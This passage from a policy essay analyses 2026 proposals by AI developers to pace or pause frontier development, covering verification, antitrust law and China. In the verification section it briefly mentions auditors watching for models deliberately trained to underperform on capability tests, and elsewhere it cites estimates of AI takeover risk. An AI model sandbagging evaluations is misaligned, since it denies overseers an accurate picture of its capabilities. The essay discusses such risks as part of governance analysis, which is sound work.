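One company's failure therefore stops the others. If four developers each have a 20% chance of producing a model that fails, there is a 59% chance that at least one will, so pauses would be common. Under Anthropic's current safety policy, by contrast, one careless rival can release Anthropic from its promise to delay.

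The scheme is attractive mainly because a company can admit to a dangerous discovery without falling behind. But the admission also delays every other company, so a developer that runs its own tests has a reason to make them easy. A single auditor would largely solve that problem.

### The offers of 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from 4 June 2026, begins with evidence that AI was already speeding up the company's research. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In a test of optimizing a small training program, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. People still chose which problems to work on, but Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow down before AI could design its own successors.

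Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about its own behavior rather than a promise, and it depends on verification systems that don't exist yet. Anthropic thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country. It also noted that someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. It left those questions open and promised to work on them with others.

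OpenAI took a different position that week, writing on 3 June that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed". Altman later named aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

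There is a good democratic argument for OpenAI's position, since nobody elected Altman or Amodei. But the position does not require OpenAI to do anything until governments act. In the same essay, Altman and Pachocki listed an automated AI researcher first among the company's three main goals and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that people will need this help to make AI safe. Automated AI research is also the work that an international organization would most likely have to slow.

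By September the companies sounded more alike. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic with more capable agents.

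Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) described Hassabis as more cautious. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted it was unclear how far they would go. Two months later, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still thought nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

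Amodei's essay proposes a three-step plan. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to improve alignment.

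His second essay, on 30 November, turned this into five principles for a law:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
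5. The government would control the pace by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect a company from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this proposal clearly reaches models that a company uses only internally. It is also much more specific than what Anthropic and OpenAI offered in June:

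| | Strictest version of *Coordinated Pausing* | Anthropic, 4 June | OpenAI, 3 and 8 June | Amodei's proposed law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must join | Every developer the law covers | Several leading developers in several countries | Governments, and eventually an international body | Every frontier developer the law covers |
| What they limit | Research related to a dangerous model | Frontier development | Frontier development | Automated AI research, training, internal use and release |
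| Trigger | A failed test | Open | "When needed" | Much greater capability, or an unacceptable risk |
| Check | Compulsory tests | Verification systems that don't exist yet | Left to governments | Outside testers and embedded evaluators |
| Consequence | Legal penalties | Open | Left to governments | The government can block the model |

### What companies do without waiting for rivals

Anthropic has gone furthest on its own, by letting in METR's evaluators, adopting a 14-day waiting period and delaying its next pretraining run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But Anthropic wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one it has adopted. Much of the difference is presumably because Anthropic thinks it can't wait that long while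 its rivals don't have to.

OpenAI has paused training under its own rules, but it leaves any general limit on the pace of development to governments. It has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, and expects to support bills that materially raise safety standards. Google DeepMind and SpaceX do not appear to have slowed down in a comparable way since their leaders endorsed doing so.

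The AI Futures Project, the group whose takeoff scenario Gan borrowed, has estimated how much time the various measures would gain. The first three estimates in this table come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and the last comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, or slightly more |
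| A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months before the same two milestones |
| A 15% cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year before the "intelligence explosion" |

These medians come from one group's model and are very uncertain. The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during a waiting period.

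Capping the share of computing power spent on capabilities research would have a much larger effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on this research, so a 15% cap would cut that work by about three quarters. The company could use the rest of its computing power for safety research or sell it to customers.

Amodei prefers limits that depend on how safe a model is. AI Futures Project agreed in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that such limits would be ideal if done well, because they would reward a company for being careful. A fixed cap slows every company, and much of the extra time it provides comes early, when models are less dangerous. But safety-based limits rely on assessors, who can disagree or come under pressure from companies, and a government can use their judgments against a company it dislikes. A fixed cap, though crude, is probably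 the better place to start for rivals that don't trust one another.

### Checking on a rival

Being able to check on a rival greatly reduces the trust that an agreement requires. In the assurance game, a developer should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so too. Suppose an evaluator has a probability d of catching a cheating rival early enough for the honest company to speed up again without loss. The developer then needs a confidence of only:

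(1 − d) / (2 − d)

This is 33% if evaluators catch half of all cheats and 9% if they catch nine in ten.

Evaluators embedded in a company could do a lot of this. For example, they could confirm that the company stayed below a 15% cap without revealing what the research was about.

But evaluators can see only the company that admits them. OpenAI can learn little from METR's work at Anthropic about whether to slow down unless METR can publish a clear verdict. Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence in METR's November report. Anthropic likewise needs evaluators at OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Amodei writes that the White House has recommended similar steps to the whole industry, in an agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence.

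Evaluators also can't punish anyone. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Even the threat of penalties may not be enough, since Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it when it collapsed in 2023.

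Deciding what counts as safety research is harder, because much of it also makes models more capable and companies have an incentive to label their work as safety. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results from whatever they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly did capabilities work under that label would then be paying for research it had to share with its rivals. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of these experiments, making them less useful. The group would therefore start with 5% of computing power and raise the requirement to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

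A company that sells computing power to customers could also cheat by having a customer use its model to produce training data and then buying the data back. The group's rules would forbid that, along with training on customers' conversations. Auditors would also watch for models trained to do badly on capability tests.

Verification between countries is even harder. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that its inputs have many other uses. It cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could count the 2,692 missiles that the two countries destroyed. But in 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew after failing to get Russia to comply.

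Devices that monitor traffic on the cables inside data centers might help show whether a rival is training a large model. Chips that train a large model together usually need to exchange much more data than chips that answer users' questions. The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop these devices now and to keep track of where chips go, because an agreement can't cover data centers that nobody knows about.

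### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a private agreement. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. If four companies agreed to release fewer or weaker models, a court might treat that as an illegal limit on output. Anyone who proves damage can recover three times the amount. Subscribers have already sued four developers over an alleged pact to slow down.

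Safety is a weak defense for an agreement between competitors under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The government has also brought an antitrust case over slowing technology. In 1969 it accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled.

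Even a public offer can cause legal trouble. In 2006 Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, settled with the Federal Trade Commission over a conference call with investors in which its chief executive had, in effect, told its only rival how the two could stop competing for each other's customers. Amodei's essays are very different, since they ask for government support and concern public safety. But a chief executive who announced an exact research cap and invited three rivals to match it would need careful legal advice.

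Some forms of cooperation are much safer than others:

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking Congress together for a speed limit | Very low | The law protects petitions to the government, even by competitors |
| Obeying a speed limit in a federal law | Very low | Congress imposed the limit |
| Slowing down alone | Low | There is no agreement |
| Sharing information about cyberattacks | Low | Federal agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to be a problem |
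| Agreeing on common safety tests | Low to moderate | Courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition |
| Agreeing on release dates or a research cap | High | The companies would be limiting competition directly |

The federal government could give the riskier forms of cooperation some legal protection. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give participants a defense against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic asked regulators in 2023 for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. The state legislators who asked developers in September to negotiate a pacing framework can't exempt them from federal antitrust law.

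Antitrust law is a good reason for companies not to agree privately on how fast to develop AI. It doesn't stop them from slowing down alone or from telling Congress exactly which limits they would accept.

### Companies and countries that stay out

A federal law would bind American developers whether or not they agreed to it. A voluntary agreement would be much weaker, because a company that stayed out could catch up within months. Foreign developers are the main problem for both approaches, and Chinese developers are the closest competitors.

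The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It still thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. A slowdown would also give American companies time to improve their security. If China can steal a model as soon as an American company builds it, racing ahead doesn't create much of a lead.

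Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, considers computing power more important than a few months of research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and this advantage will matter more as AI systems take over the research, because more chips can run more AI researchers. The advantage could shrink if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. Still, these arguments make a slowdown of several months look tolerable, though they don't justify one of several years.

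Amodei wants talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls in place. He has a reason to want both, since the controls protect the lead that would let the United States slow down without being overtaken. But China would be agreeing to slow down while the United States restricted its access to chips, and might reasonably suspect that the purpose was to keep it behind.

At least some Chinese observers are suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before *When AI builds itself* appeared. It also describes the document as a call for the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause, though Anthropic wrote only that the world should have the option to do so.

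The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but as far as outsiders know, they are not yet discussing a shared limit on pace. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China, in its account of the meeting, said AI should stay "always under human control". A hotline could help in an emergency, but neither country can use it to check what the other is training.

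### Should the United States pause first?

Lifland thinks Amodei has the order wrong. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

The argument depends on how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland expects it to take many years, far more than the American lead allows, so he sees a slowdown by one country mainly as a way to get an agreement with the other.

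In its August proposal, the group illustrates its fear with made-up figures. Rules in the United States alone reduce the probability of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies over about 17 months. If these figures are anywhere near right, a domestic slowdown is worth having but still leaves a terrible risk.

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI has great benefits. Goertzel notes that the White House also pushed back against Amodei's milder proposal in September. Another possible objection is that a government has less leverage once it has given up what the other side wants. Lifland's plan partly answers this, since the United States could end its pause.

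A pause would certainly require a sacrifice, unlike another statement of concern. China might still not believe the signal, because a country that can resume at will hasn't committed itself. The AI Futures Project was divided in August, when some members thought aggressive pacing would already be clearly good and others thought it neutral or only weakly good. An audited cap on research would be a less demanding first step and would give China a model it could eventually copy. The cap would gain about a year at most, so negotiations would have to start at the same time.

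### Do the offers cost anything?

Goertzel calls the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive" in his title, meaning that it was designed to fail. Häggström compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50, but after the November essay he revised that to 85. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

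A conditional offer to slow down has a low expected cost if its condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose slowing down would cost a company $10 billion and there is a 2% chance that its rivals will agree to verification. The expected cost of the offer is $200 million. If the company works to raise that chance to 20%, the expected cost rises to $2 billion. The best test of a company's sincerity is therefore how hard it tries to get its condition met.

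Anthropic does fairly well on this test. It gave evaluators access before its rivals did, promised to research verification and asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own models. OpenAI has done less that outsiders can observe, though Altman has talked to the White House about building the tools for pacing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Neither company appears to have published terms precise enough for a rival to know when it had met them, so each can keep saying that it is waiting for the other.

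Häggström's moral argument is also stronger than the usual reply to it. A company that can't wait 60 days alone might still manage 30, and Anthropic hasn't explained in any detail why it can't wait longer than 14. Amodei does call the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

### Do the leaders want to freeze their lead?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was about to sell shares. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's fears a convenient way to crush the competition.

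Whether a slowdown would favor the leaders depends on what it limits. Under a cap that applies the same percentage to everyone, a company with twice as much computing power as its rival can still do twice as much research, so the cap tends to preserve the existing order. By contrast, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that is behind can catch up while the leader waits. Amodei would be unlikely to choose such a rule if his aim were to protect Anthropic's lead.

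All the leading companies might profit from slowing down together. They could spend less on research and sell their existing models for longer, while customers would get fewer improvements for their money. Amodei himself presents coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. That prospect makes an agreement more likely, but it is also why antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and why the companies shouldn't set the limits themselves. Karpf thinks the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. OpenAI, in its stated position, and Amodei, in his proposed law, both largely accept this.
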